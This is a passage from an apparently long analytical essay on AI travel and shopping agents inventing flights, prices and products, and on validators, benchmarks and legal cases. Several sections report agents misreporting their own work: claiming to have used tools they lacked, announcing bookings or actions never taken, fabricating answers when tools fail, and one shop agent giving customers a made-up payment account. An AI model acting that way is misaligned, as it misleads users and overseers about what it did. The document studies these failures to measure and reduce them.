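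United's contract with passengers now forbids using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else, according to the wording Schlappig quotes in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026). The ban applies even if the passenger supervises the agent or approves what it does, so a signed approval like those Google's protocol records would not by itself make the agent's use permissible. The definition of an agent is broad enough to include flight-search software, and Schlappig warns that the rule could cover tools for finding seats that can be bought with miles.

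United may also have commercial reasons. In Aviation Week's *AI*, a senior United executive said that AI's effect on airline retailing depends on who ultimately controls it. The word "unauthorised" also lets the airline admit agents it approves.

American Airlines also sets conditions. It requires service providers to get its express written permission before they use its platforms, and it may deny access to a customer if someone else makes a booking for her that breaks its terms. An earlier version of those terms made customers fully responsible for any AI tool acting on their behalf.

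If an agent can't query United, it can leave out United's flights, but the user may then miss the cheapest seat. It can use fares from another source, but they may be out of date. Or it can recommend a United flight and leave her to check that it exists when she books it herself. If the agent made up a $240 flight, she will find out on United's site, but by then a $300 seat on another airline may be gone.

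### What the checks miss

The most obvious limit is that a validator can approve a real option that doesn't suit the user, such as the $325 flight when she asked for the cheapest. Defenders can answer that her wishes belong among the conditions, as they do in Hao and colleagues' planner. This works for price, dates and stops, but less well for wishes she never stated, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues leave preferences to soft critics and offer no guarantee about them.

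Turning her wishes into conditions can also introduce invented facts. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that she has no bag to check. The solver will enforce "no checked bag" as strictly as a condition she really set, and the cheapest fare it finds may not be the cheapest for her. The remedy is to show her the list of conditions before the search starts, because she can spot a false one much more easily in that list than in a finished itinerary.

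False descriptions are harder to deal with. A real hotel may have a room for $120 and advertise it as quiet when it faces a motorway. The validator will find that the agent's description matches the listing, and a signature will prove only that the hotel wrote the listing. Defenders can reply that the falsehood comes from the seller, not the agent, and that a signed description gives the guest evidence for a complaint. That evidence helps her after a bad night, but it doesn't help the agent choose a better room.

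Databases can be wrong about prices too, but defenders have a better answer here because the seller sets the price. If an airline's booking system offers a seat at $300, takes the money and issues a ticket, the fare was $300. The seller's live record largely settles prices, availability and refund terms, so a statement about them that the agent can trace to that record is very likely to be accurate. Software can therefore come close to guaranteeing the terms of a deal, but it can't guarantee the quality of what the buyer gets, such as whether a room is quiet, because the seller can't make that true by recording it.

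Software that checks an agent's facts against a correct database can still approve errors if it misinterprets the data. For example, a column headed "fare" may leave out taxes, and a validator that compares the agent's price with that column will approve $300 for a ticket that costs $345. In *Semantic Grounding as a Hallucination Mitigation Layer for Reliable AI Agents*, Tuteja, Bisht and Bedi address this problem by using small language models to work out what the fields in a company's data mean, and asking a person about the uncertain cases, before an agent plans anything. They argue that this improves reliability more than a larger model would.

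Outside travel, there may be no database to check against. No catalogue lists every pair of headphones sold on the web, so a validator can't assume that a product missing from a catalogue is invented. Accepting any product with a web page will let through fake shops, but accepting only sellers whose systems the validator can query will rule out some genuine bargains. Defenders of validation would choose the narrower rule for purchases, and its cost may be modest. Suppose that for one purchase in ten, a seller outside the catalogue is $30 cheaper. The rule then costs $3 per purchase on average, and it pays for itself if it prevents one $300 loss per hundred purchases.

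A validator also checks only the actions the model proposes. If the agent wrongly tells the user that every direct flight is full, or that she should wait because a $240 fare is coming, there is no purchase to block. A check on purchases also doesn't cover the agent's final report, which may announce a booking the agent never made. A developer can prevent some of these errors by having ordinary code write the important parts, such as the list of available flights and the confirmation. But the model becomes less useful to the user as the software writes more of the conversation.

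Retries add a further risk if the validator is imperfect. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of false options, and a model proposes 15 different ones in a row. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

if the errors are independent. A loop that looks safe at each step can thus be fairly unsafe as a whole, and a developer should limit the number of attempts or send the request to a person after a few rejections.

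Defenders' best argument is that a validator's mistakes are easier to repair than a model's. Once a developer finds that a price check leaves out taxes, she can fix it for every later booking by every copy of the agent. Training a model to stop making the same mistake doesn't guarantee that it will stop. For a service that makes a million bookings a year, this is a strong reason to put the guarantee in the software wherever a reliable record exists.

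### Whether the model becomes more rational

A system that blocks the $240 booking behaves better, but the model inside it still generates nonexistent flights, just as a speed limiter keeps a car within the limit without making its driver more careful. In Jiang and colleagues' broad sense of "agent", the system as a whole is more rational, but by the evidence standard the model's belief in the flight is as unfounded as before, if it has beliefs at all.

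The validator's rejection gives the model new evidence. The rational response to "no such flight" is to drop the $240 fare from the comparison rather than propose the same flight again, although the system blocks the flight either way. The validator should word its rejection as a clear error, because Gemini 2.5 Flash invented nothing after receiving that kind of reply.

The checks might also improve the model over time. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that plans that pass the critics would make better training data than a model's unchecked output. Training on them might teach a model to propose fewer impossible trips.

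A validator also changes which proposals are worth making. When a failed attempt meant losing the $300 seat and paying $380, the agent needed to be at least 57% sure of the $240 fare. Suppose instead that the software holds the $300 seat while it checks, and that each check costs 10 cents. A correct guess saves $60, so a guess is worth checking if it has more than a 1-in-600 chance of being right. The agent can then reasonably propose a fare that is probably wrong, provided it doesn't present that fare to the user as one she can buy.

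## Whether invented options make decisions worse

The harm done by invented options matters most to the two views that weigh losses against gains. If an agent may act on calibrated guesses, the harm from a failed booking determines how sure it has to be, so it could guess freely if inventions were harmless. Validators are worth using only if they prevent losses larger than their expense and the bargains they rule out. People who make true facts a condition of rational choice would object to a made-up fare even if it did no harm, but their view owes much of its appeal to the idea that false beliefs keep people from their goals. People who hold the evidence standard don't need to know how much harm inventions do, because they judge a choice by the information the agent had, regardless of how the choice turned out.

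Even if an agent seldom invents flights, it may pick invented ones more often than it would by choosing at random, because it picks the flight that looks best and an invented flight can look very good.

### Why the best-looking option is often a mistake

Suppose three hotel rooms are each worth $100 a night to a user, and an agent estimates their value with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent picks the room with the highest estimate, which averages about $108, so the user expects a room worth about $8 a night more than the one she gets.

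*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect is weaker when the options differ a lot in true value, because a small error is then less likely to change which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper replaced some wrong figures but kept this finding.

With an invented fare, the error can be much larger than a few dollars. Suppose an agent compares four real fares with one invented fare and picks the cheapest. If all five come independently from the same range, each has the same chance of being the lowest, so the agent picks the invented one 20% of the time. Now suppose that the real fares can fall anywhere between $300 and $400, while the invented one can fall anywhere between $200 and $400, because no airline has to make money on it. Half the time it is below $300 and must be the cheapest. The other half of the time it competes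 with the real fares on equal terms and wins one time in five. The chance that the agent picks it is therefore

½ · 1 + ½ · ⅕ = 60%

Searching more widely barely lowers the chance that the agent picks the invented fare. With 20 real fares instead of four, the chance is still about 52%, and it never falls below 50% however many real fares the agent finds. If the agent invents a second fare in the same way, the chance that it picks one of the two invented fares rises to 83%.

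These figures depend on invented fares being lower or more spread out than real ones. A model that invented only typical fares for the route would choose an invented fare about 20% of the time, and one that invented only fares above $400 would never choose one. The 60% figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how often agents go wrong.

Picking an invented fare also costs the user less, on average, than the difference between that fare and the best real one. In the 60% example, the invented fares the agent picks are on average about $61 cheaper than the best real fare. The user will be disappointed by that amount, but she doesn't lose it, because she could never have had the lower price. If the booking fails at once and the cheapest real seat is still there, she loses a few seconds. If that seat sells in the meantime, she pays the next fare up, which averages about $20 more.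 Over all her trips, including those on which the agent picks a real fare, that comes to about $12 a trip.

### Correcting for fares that look too good

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In a standard version of this adjustment, the agent pulls each doubtful fare towards the typical fare on the route:

adjusted fare = *w* · stated fare + (1 − *w*) · typical fare

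The weight *w* is *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of real fares and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors in the agent's information. Suppose fares on the route average $350 with a standard deviation of $30, and the errors in the fares the agent remembers have a standard deviation of $40. Then *w* is 900/2,500, or 0.36. A remembered fare of $240 is adjusted to about $310, so it ranks behind a confirmed seat at $300.

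This works for a fare that the agent once saw and half remembers. A fare that the model made up contains no information about what the airline charges, so its weight should be zero, and the agent should expect to pay the typical $350 if the flight exists. But the agent can apply this rule only if it can tell invented fares from remembered ones. That requires a record of where each fare came from, which is a good argument for the version of the grounding requirement under which facts must be traceable.

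### Harm that a failed booking does not reveal

An error can also make a real option look worse. Suppose the agent invents a price of $380 for the real $300 flight. It then books the $325 flight, the booking succeeds, and the user unknowingly pays $25 too much. Errors that make an option look better tend to be discovered when someone tries to act on them. This kind stays hidden because the agent passes over the option, so counting failed bookings will understate the harm.

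Invented options can also displace real ones. If an agent shows the user only the three cheapest flights on its list and two are invented, she has one real flight to choose from, and it may leave at 5 a.m. She might have preferred the fourth or fifth flight on the list.

A false price for one item can lead to a bad decision about another. Suppose a user has $900 for a flight and three nights in a hotel. The agent has accurate information about the hotel but a false price of $240 for the flight. It books a non-refundable room at $220 a night, which uses up the other $660. The cheapest real flight costs $300, so she is $60 over budget and can't get her money back on the room.

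Shopping agents make this kind of mistake. *AgenticShop* (2026), which tests how well agents pick products for particular users, reports several examples from models with web search. Some models made up the product codes in Amazon links and then explained in detail why the products suited the user. Others gave working links but said the products were within budget when the real prices were above it.

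### A test in which one invention fails the plan

In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models plan whole trips in a sandbox, a closed test environment with a fixed database. The database holds 212,530 synthetic but mutually consistent records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Each of the 800 tasks gives a budget, trip length and number of travellers, and most also mention a kind of traveller, such as someone with pets.

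No valid plan exists for 267 of the tasks. In a third of these, the user insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that isn't in the database. In another third, part of the route has no direct flight, and in the rest the budget is too small. The agent has to refuse and give the right reason.

A program scores every plan by fixed rules, without a language model as judge. It looks up each flight by its number, cities and times, each hotel and attraction by name and city, and each car by type and city. If any item is missing from the database, the whole plan fails. Qi and colleagues rejected partial credit because a long, otherwise correct itinerary could then score well despite containing a made-up hotel. For every task, they also supply an answer that gets full marks, which shows that a perfect score is possible.

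The table below shows the results for seven of the models. The "timings work" column covers opening hours and travel time between stops, and "needs met" covers the budget, the cities, and everything the user asked for or implied. The last column is the percentage of the 533 solvable tasks that the agent got entirely right.

| Model | No inventions | Timings work | Needs met | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
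| GPT-5.6 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 50.7 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.9 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 17.1 |
| GLM-5 | 90.1 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 13.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 76.2 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6 | 14.1 | 30.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Nova-Pro | 72.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 avoided inventions almost equally often, but GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan more than nine times as often. Grok-4.3 invented things on about a quarter of the tasks but did slightly better overall than DeepSeek-V3.2.

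DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly failed on travel time. The scoring program requires 115 minutes between two places 100 km apart, for example, so a plan that allows only an hour fails. DeepSeek-V3.2 allowed too little travel time at least once on 85.4% of the tasks to which the check applied, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's main weakness was needs that the user implied but didn't state. Someone travelling with pets, for example, needs a hotel with facilities such as pet-friendly rooms. GPT-5.6 failed to meet such needs on 53.7% of the tasks that mentioned a kind of traveller.

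Accurate facts are far from enough to make a good plan. Removing GPT-5.6's inventions would have raised its score by less than eight points, to about 54%, even if every task on which it invented something had been solvable and its plan otherwise perfect. Teaching it to look for pet-friendly hotels would improve its trips more than removing the inventions would.

TREK is weaker evidence that true facts are necessary, because Qi and colleagues' scoring requires them. That requirement is sensible, since a traveller can't stay in a hotel that doesn't exist. But it treats an invented flight, which could ruin the trip, the same as an invented museum, which might waste an hour. The scores therefore don't measure how much harm an invention does.

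The rule also misses invented prices, so an agent that lists a real $300 flight at $240 passes the check for inventions. But the program uses the true prices to test the plan against the budget, so the plan can still fail if a false price leads the agent to overspend. That could happen easily in about half of the solvable tasks, where the budget is only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid trip. With a looser budget, the same false price would probably not affect the score.

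The rule also counts some real places as inventions. Nova-Pro sent a traveller to Hagia Sophia in Istanbul and the White Tower in Thessaloniki, which are famous landmarks but are missing from the synthetic database. These suggestions were accurate but not grounded. Failing the plan was right in a test of whether an agent sticks to its sources, although the visit to Hagia Sophia would have been fine for a real tourist.

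Qi and colleagues couldn't run Anthropic's Claude models from their location, and they treat 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models could score. Newer models may well score higher. The gap between avoiding invented options and planning well is a more useful result because all 15 models show it.

### Studies that measure what a bad choice costs

Measuring the loss requires knowing the best option the agent could have chosen. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, worked this out for 281 trips to American national parks by listing every valid combination of hotel, flight and permit in a database of real offers. If *f* is what the user wants to minimise, such as the total price, *x*′ is the agent's choice and *x*\* is the best one, the loss is

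|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*\*)|

The leading models met all the user's firm conditions on 70% to 90% of the tasks, but they chose one of the best available trips on only 20% to 60%. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to too little searching. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 checked only two dates in August for a user who was free all month and wanted the cheapest trip. Letting models write programs to search with improved their choices. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of choices in the top tenth of valid trips rose from 57% to 66%.

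These losses come from real options that the agent never found. Every offer in the database has its own identifier, so a plan with an invented offer would count as invalid, as would a plan with a real hotel that breaks the user's conditions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents buy from other agents, also compares the benefit to consumers with the best possible result. There too, agents did better when they were given the three best-matching businesses instead of having to search for them.

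An experiment could isolate the effect of invented options by running the same agent on the same trips twice, once with an invented option planted in its notes and once without, and comparing the losses. Neither of these studies does that. The experiment would also show how often the agent notices and removes the planted option.

A study of shopping agents comes closer to answering this question because it recorded both what the agents made up and what they bought. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small models in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. A language model played a customer with a hidden list of things to buy. The agent succeeded if the cart ended up with exactly those products in the right quantities.

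Two of the eight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, made up product attributes about four times as often as the others. GPT-OSS 20B still came second on correct carts, at 54%, while Qwen3 30B came last, at 30%. Another likely reason for Qwen3 30B's poor result is that it did too little. It made the fewest tool calls of any model, and 63% of its conversations ran out of turns. It also had the highest rate of reporting actions it had never taken, which could directly leave a product out of the cart.

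The study is evidence against a simple link between inventions and failed purchases, but it doesn't show that false descriptions do little harm to people who rely on them. The simulated customer already knows which products it wants, so if an agent falsely says that a jacket is waterproof, the customer still holds out for the jacket on its list. A real shopper who doesn't know which jacket she wants could buy the wrong one.

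Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, took valid itineraries based on TREK, made one flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, and had several systems fix the plan. An invented booking discovered late creates much the same problem, so the results give a rough measure of the repair it would require. One system, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash to read the request and a solver to build a new trip from scratch, changed 6.6 items on average and kept about 65% of the original plan. A repair program without a language model changed one item and kept 93%. Both succeeded on about 96% of the 375 cases in which a repair was possible.

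An agent that discovers late that an option was invented can recover with little extra work if it replaces only that option. But an invented option may be harder to replace than a cancelled booking. For example, the agent may have planned the rest of a trip around an invented flight whose price and timetable no real airline offers.

### A refund rule that did not exist

The best-documented case of a customer acting on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full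 price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (Two slips in its addition cost Moffatt C$20. On its own figures for the fares and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the reduced fare, so the false rule changed the decision and the damages are a fair measure of the loss. Most reports of AI errors leave out what the person would otherwise have done.

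Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that the correct policy was on another page, which the chatbot's answer linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. The law required Air Canada to take "reasonable care to ensure their representations are accurate and not misleading", and it had not.

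Reasonable care is a weaker requirement than truth, since a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might meet it even if the chatbot was wrong on one occasion. The evidence standard for rational choice is weaker than truth in the same way. Both sides were held to a standard of reasonableness, since Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

The case is a limited guide to agents. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. It may have been repeating a badly written script. In a message to a list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial. The chatbot also belonged to the seller, so the ruling doesn't settle who should pay when a traveller's own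 agent makes up an airline's refund rule.

Even so, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an overview in the financial press, traces companies' legal exposure for chatbot errors to this decision. In a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. But a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and hadn't believed the claim. Defamation has different rules from negligent misrepresentation, but in both cases it mattered whether anyone had reason to rely on the false statement. When a booking agent acts without showing its user the facts, the user has no chance to doubt them.

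### Travellers and a shop

*The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* (BBC, 2025) reports that a guide in Peru met two tourists who planned to hike on their own to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They had a vivid AI-written description of the canyon and had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near Mollepata. The guide warned that people who follow such advice can end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal. In the same report, a couple in Japan were stuck at the top of a real mountain because ChatGPT had given them the wrong closing time for the ropeway down.

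Both cases involve a kind of harm that a price comparison leaves out. A booking system would have rejected a ticket to the canyon, but walking up a mountain doesn't require a ticket, so the traveller is the first to discover the error. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish how common this is.

A survey by Greetwell, a travel concierge company, is weak evidence that invented options make decisions worse. According to Stacker's *Survey* (2026), one in six travellers who used AI said it had recommended a place, tour or activity that wasn't real, and 55% reported at least one bad recommendation of any kind. Greetwell sells help with planning trips, so it benefits if people distrust AI, the free alternative. The one-in-six figure also counts recommendations rather than decisions, so it would include someone who looked up a made-up waterfall, found nothing and lost only a minute before going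 elsewhere.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

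The agent also made bad decisions when it had the facts it needed and invented nothing. It let customers talk it into discounts, gave some products away, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The metal cubes are an intermediate case, because the agent guessed at a price when it could have found out what they cost.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools and required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic, and the shop's money-losing weeks became rare. Because several things changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the checks alone.

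## Whether tools keep an agent to the facts

Jiang and colleagues would keep an agent to the facts by giving the model tools. An agent that can call a flight search, for example, doesn't need to guess fares. Kambhampati and colleagues expect the model to keep guessing, so they would have a validator check its output before it reaches the booking page. How much the two approaches differ depends on how well tools work. A validator would rarely have anything to reject if the agent always called its search and used only what came back. But if the agent makes up flights even with a good search available, better tools can't replace the validator.

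An agent can still make up facts when it has tools. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented flight HAT385 while working with an airline's tools. It is harder to say how often this happens, and why.

### Too few searches, or too much to read

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which Hao and colleagues later ran their solver, was an early test of whether tools keep an agent to the facts. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and gives the agent six tools for searching cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. The tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records, mostly flights. A program can therefore look up everything in a finished plan, and Xie and colleagues count any item outside the database as a hallucination.

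The researchers ran GPT-4-Turbo on 1,000 of the requests in two ways. When the model had to gather its own information, 31% to 37% of its plans stayed within the database, depending on how hard the requests were, compared with 72% to 79% when the researchers gave it the information.

Xie and colleagues trace much of this gap to searches the agent never made. A three-day trip needs a flight search in each direction, but on average the agent saved only 0.7 flight results to its notes. For a seven-day trip it saved 0.8, while the reference plans used four. The plan still has a line for the flight home, which the model either leaves blank or fills with something plausible. Other searches failed because some agents assumed the wrong dates. The database covers 2022, and these agents kept searching the same wrong dates after getting no results.

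Even when the model was given all the necessary information, 21% to 29% of its plans included details that weren't in the database. Missing searches can't explain these errors. The model mixed up entries, for example by using the same flight number for the outbound and return flights. The number is real, but that flight doesn't run in the other direction, so the error is closer to misreading than to invention.

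Extra text seems to make such confusion more likely. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) gave the older GPT-3.5-Turbo all the information for the same requests and measured how often it used things that weren't there. The hallucination rate was 61.1%. Cutting irrelevant material from the input lowered the rate to 49.8%, and adding one worked example lowered it further, to 40.8%. With five examples, it rose to 53.1%.

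Better models and more searching have both helped since then. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents. One searches, another lists the rules the plan must obey, a third writes the plan and a fourth checks it. If the checker decides that the information collected so far allows no valid plan, another agent works out what is missing and orders a new search. For a trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore, the first search found a driving route there but nothing for the way back, and the planner included a drive home anyway. The checker rejected the return drive because no search result supported it. The system then searched for flights in both directions and used them in the next plan.

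ATLAS, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 31.1% of the 180 requests in TravelPlanner's validation set with three rounds of checking but no further searches. Allowing up to five more searches raised this to 44.4%. ATLAS passed 35.0% of the 1,000 test requests, compared with 0.6% for GPT-4-Turbo in 2024.

A plan needs much more than real flights to pass, so these scores are a poor measure of invention. Some of the rules are odd, such as those against eating at the same restaurant twice and combining flights with driving. Giving ATLAS those two rules raised its score from 44.4% to 59.4%, and Choi and colleagues point out that the solver-based planner with the highest score had all the rules in advance. The newer test by Qi and colleagues is a better measure of invention alone, and GPT-5.6 kept to the database on 94.9% of its tasks. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison with GPT-4-Turbo's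 31% to 37%, but newer models with tools clearly invent far less than those of 2024.

### When the right tool is missing

In TravelPlanner, the agent has a tool for everything it needs. In practice, a user may ask for something no tool covers, such as the length of the security queue when the agent can only search for flights.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models say that they lack the right tool for a request. They used 296 tools, such as one that finds a restaurant's address, and for each tool wrote two requests that a model can't answer without it. The model had no tools for one request and only an irrelevant tool for the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When asked to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious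 St, Foodville, USA.

Their main experiment tested the effect of reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that require tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. One copy had to think before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

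| Training | Made something up, no tool available | Made something up, irrelevant tool available | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The copy that learned to think became much better at using tools, but much worse at detecting when it had none. Training the model to reason about school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised both rates. A general decline in the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the result, because the thinking copy's scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than three points.

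Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. The maths training barely changed its internal representations of maths questions, while it shifted those of tool questions a good deal. But training on tool tasks shifted both by similar amounts, and Yin and colleagues concede they don't have a full causal account.

The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of thinking. The thinking copy's reward doubled while the other copy's rose by about a quarter, so part of the difference may come from how thoroughly each copy learned to call tools. Every training task also came with the tools needed to solve it. Rewarding a model for calling tools, and never for declining, does little to teach it when to decline. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem with incentives in ordinary tests, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise interprets the result as a failure to teach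 abstention.

Yin and colleagues then compared ready-made models with and without reasoning. Each cell below gives the percentage of replies that contained something made up, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
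| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2 (a trillion parameters) | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Reasoning raised the rate every time, though by less than nine points in the largest models. An irrelevant tool misled even Kimi-K2 fairly often, with or without reasoning. The irrelevant-tool test is more realistic than the no-tool test for a booking agent, which always has some tools. The requests in the no-tool test also name the missing tool, which implies that it exists, unlike a user's simple request for a cheap flight. All of these models are open, and the training experiment used only a small one. Each test covers a single step, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would have noticed its mistake later.

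### Attempts to stop it

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the thinking copy. Telling it not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then trained it on pairs of replies in which the better reply used the tool if it was available and otherwise admitted that it was missing. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

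Tests of two remedies on one small model can't establish their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the agent less useful. After the second remedy, the model was still better at tool tasks than before any training, though it also made things up more often than it had then.

A different instruction worked much better in a related test. Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool rigged never to return a usable answer. When they added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The sentence probably works because it gives the model something to report other than an answer, whereas Yin and colleagues' instruction only forbids something. It might do less for a model that had been through Yin and colleagues' training.

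Telling a model to stay grounded may not help at all. Sethi and colleagues' usual prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With that instruction, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, compared with 10.2% without it. A model that takes the instruction literally may pass on a corrupted value because the tool returned it. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers examined told the model what to do when a tool fails.

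### Whether stronger models fall into the trap

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do as the user asks. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent has to get both tasks right to score, so one that refuses everything scores zero.

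Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always declined the version with the missing tool when they had completed the ordinary version. The sample was small, with fewer than 40 pairs of this kind. Some models did much worse, and GPT-5.1 declined on only 46.4% of such pairs. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the models with and without reasoning, but their results show that an agent can be good at using tools and still notice when it lacks one.

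*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that reasoning made agents more honest. Four agents worked with real files, databases and web requests in 2,100 runs, each with a fault planted in one tool. They asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% of the runs, and removing their written reasoning raised that rate by 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate, at 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed almost as many tasks but had a rate of 19.0%.

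Outside tool use, results are mixed on whether thinking reduces hallucination. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in deliberately hard conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. GPT-5 hallucinated on 71.8% of this material without thinking and 64.8% with it, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its chat model. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asks unanswerable questions about videos. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at abstaining, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but made another model worse. *TRAPSBench* concludes that the effect depends on how developers trained the reasoning.

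That explanation fits the other results best. Thinking can help an agent notice that a search reply looks wrong, but training that rewards only completed tasks can teach it to think of ways around the problem. Developers training a booking agent should therefore include tasks in which the right tool is missing and reward the agent for saying so.

### Searching the live web

In a sandbox, a search returns exactly what the database contains. On the web, an agent has to read pages written for people and extract the flights, hotels and prices from them, which gives it another chance to make something up.

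Choi and colleagues tested this by replacing TravelPlanner's database with Google Search and moving the trips to dates in the month after the experiment began, in August 2025. In ATLAS, the search agent is a language model that writes its findings in a fixed format. If it adds a hotel that no page mentions, the planner receives that hotel as a search result. The plan could then pass a test like Cao and colleagues', which checks only whether a tool returned the fact, because the search agent serves as the planner's tool.

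Choi and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, under which a plan counts as free of hallucination only if every detail comes from the search results and those results are accurate. A separate language model with its own search tool checks this. After each plan, the researchers told the system which rules it had broken and let it try again.

| System | First plan | After one correction | After two |
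|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent with no division of work | 65.0% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| A basic loop of reasoning and searching | 76.2% | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| ATLAS | 76.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |

The single agent often relied on its training instead of searching. The basic loop searched but still made up details in its itineraries, and pointing them out didn't help. ATLAS's first plans were no better than the basic loop's, with nearly a quarter containing made-up details, and it improved only after receiving corrections.

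This supports checking the model from outside. Live search alone left both systems at 76%, and a user planning a real trip has no researcher to point out that a restaurant doesn't exist. But the basic loop also received corrections and did not improve, so outside checks help much more when the agent can act on them.

The 92.2% may be too high. The judge was built on the same model as the agents, so it could share their mistakes. It searched the web for evidence that each detail existed, but evidence that a hotel exists doesn't show that a room is free on the night. Choi and colleagues also dropped the requirements about room types and house rules because a web search seldom finds them, yet an agent is most likely to invent facts that are hard to find. Some newer travel tests, such as *Trip+* (2026), still use a fixed sandbox, which avoids these difficulties but doesn't test live availability.

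### Grounded in the wrong page

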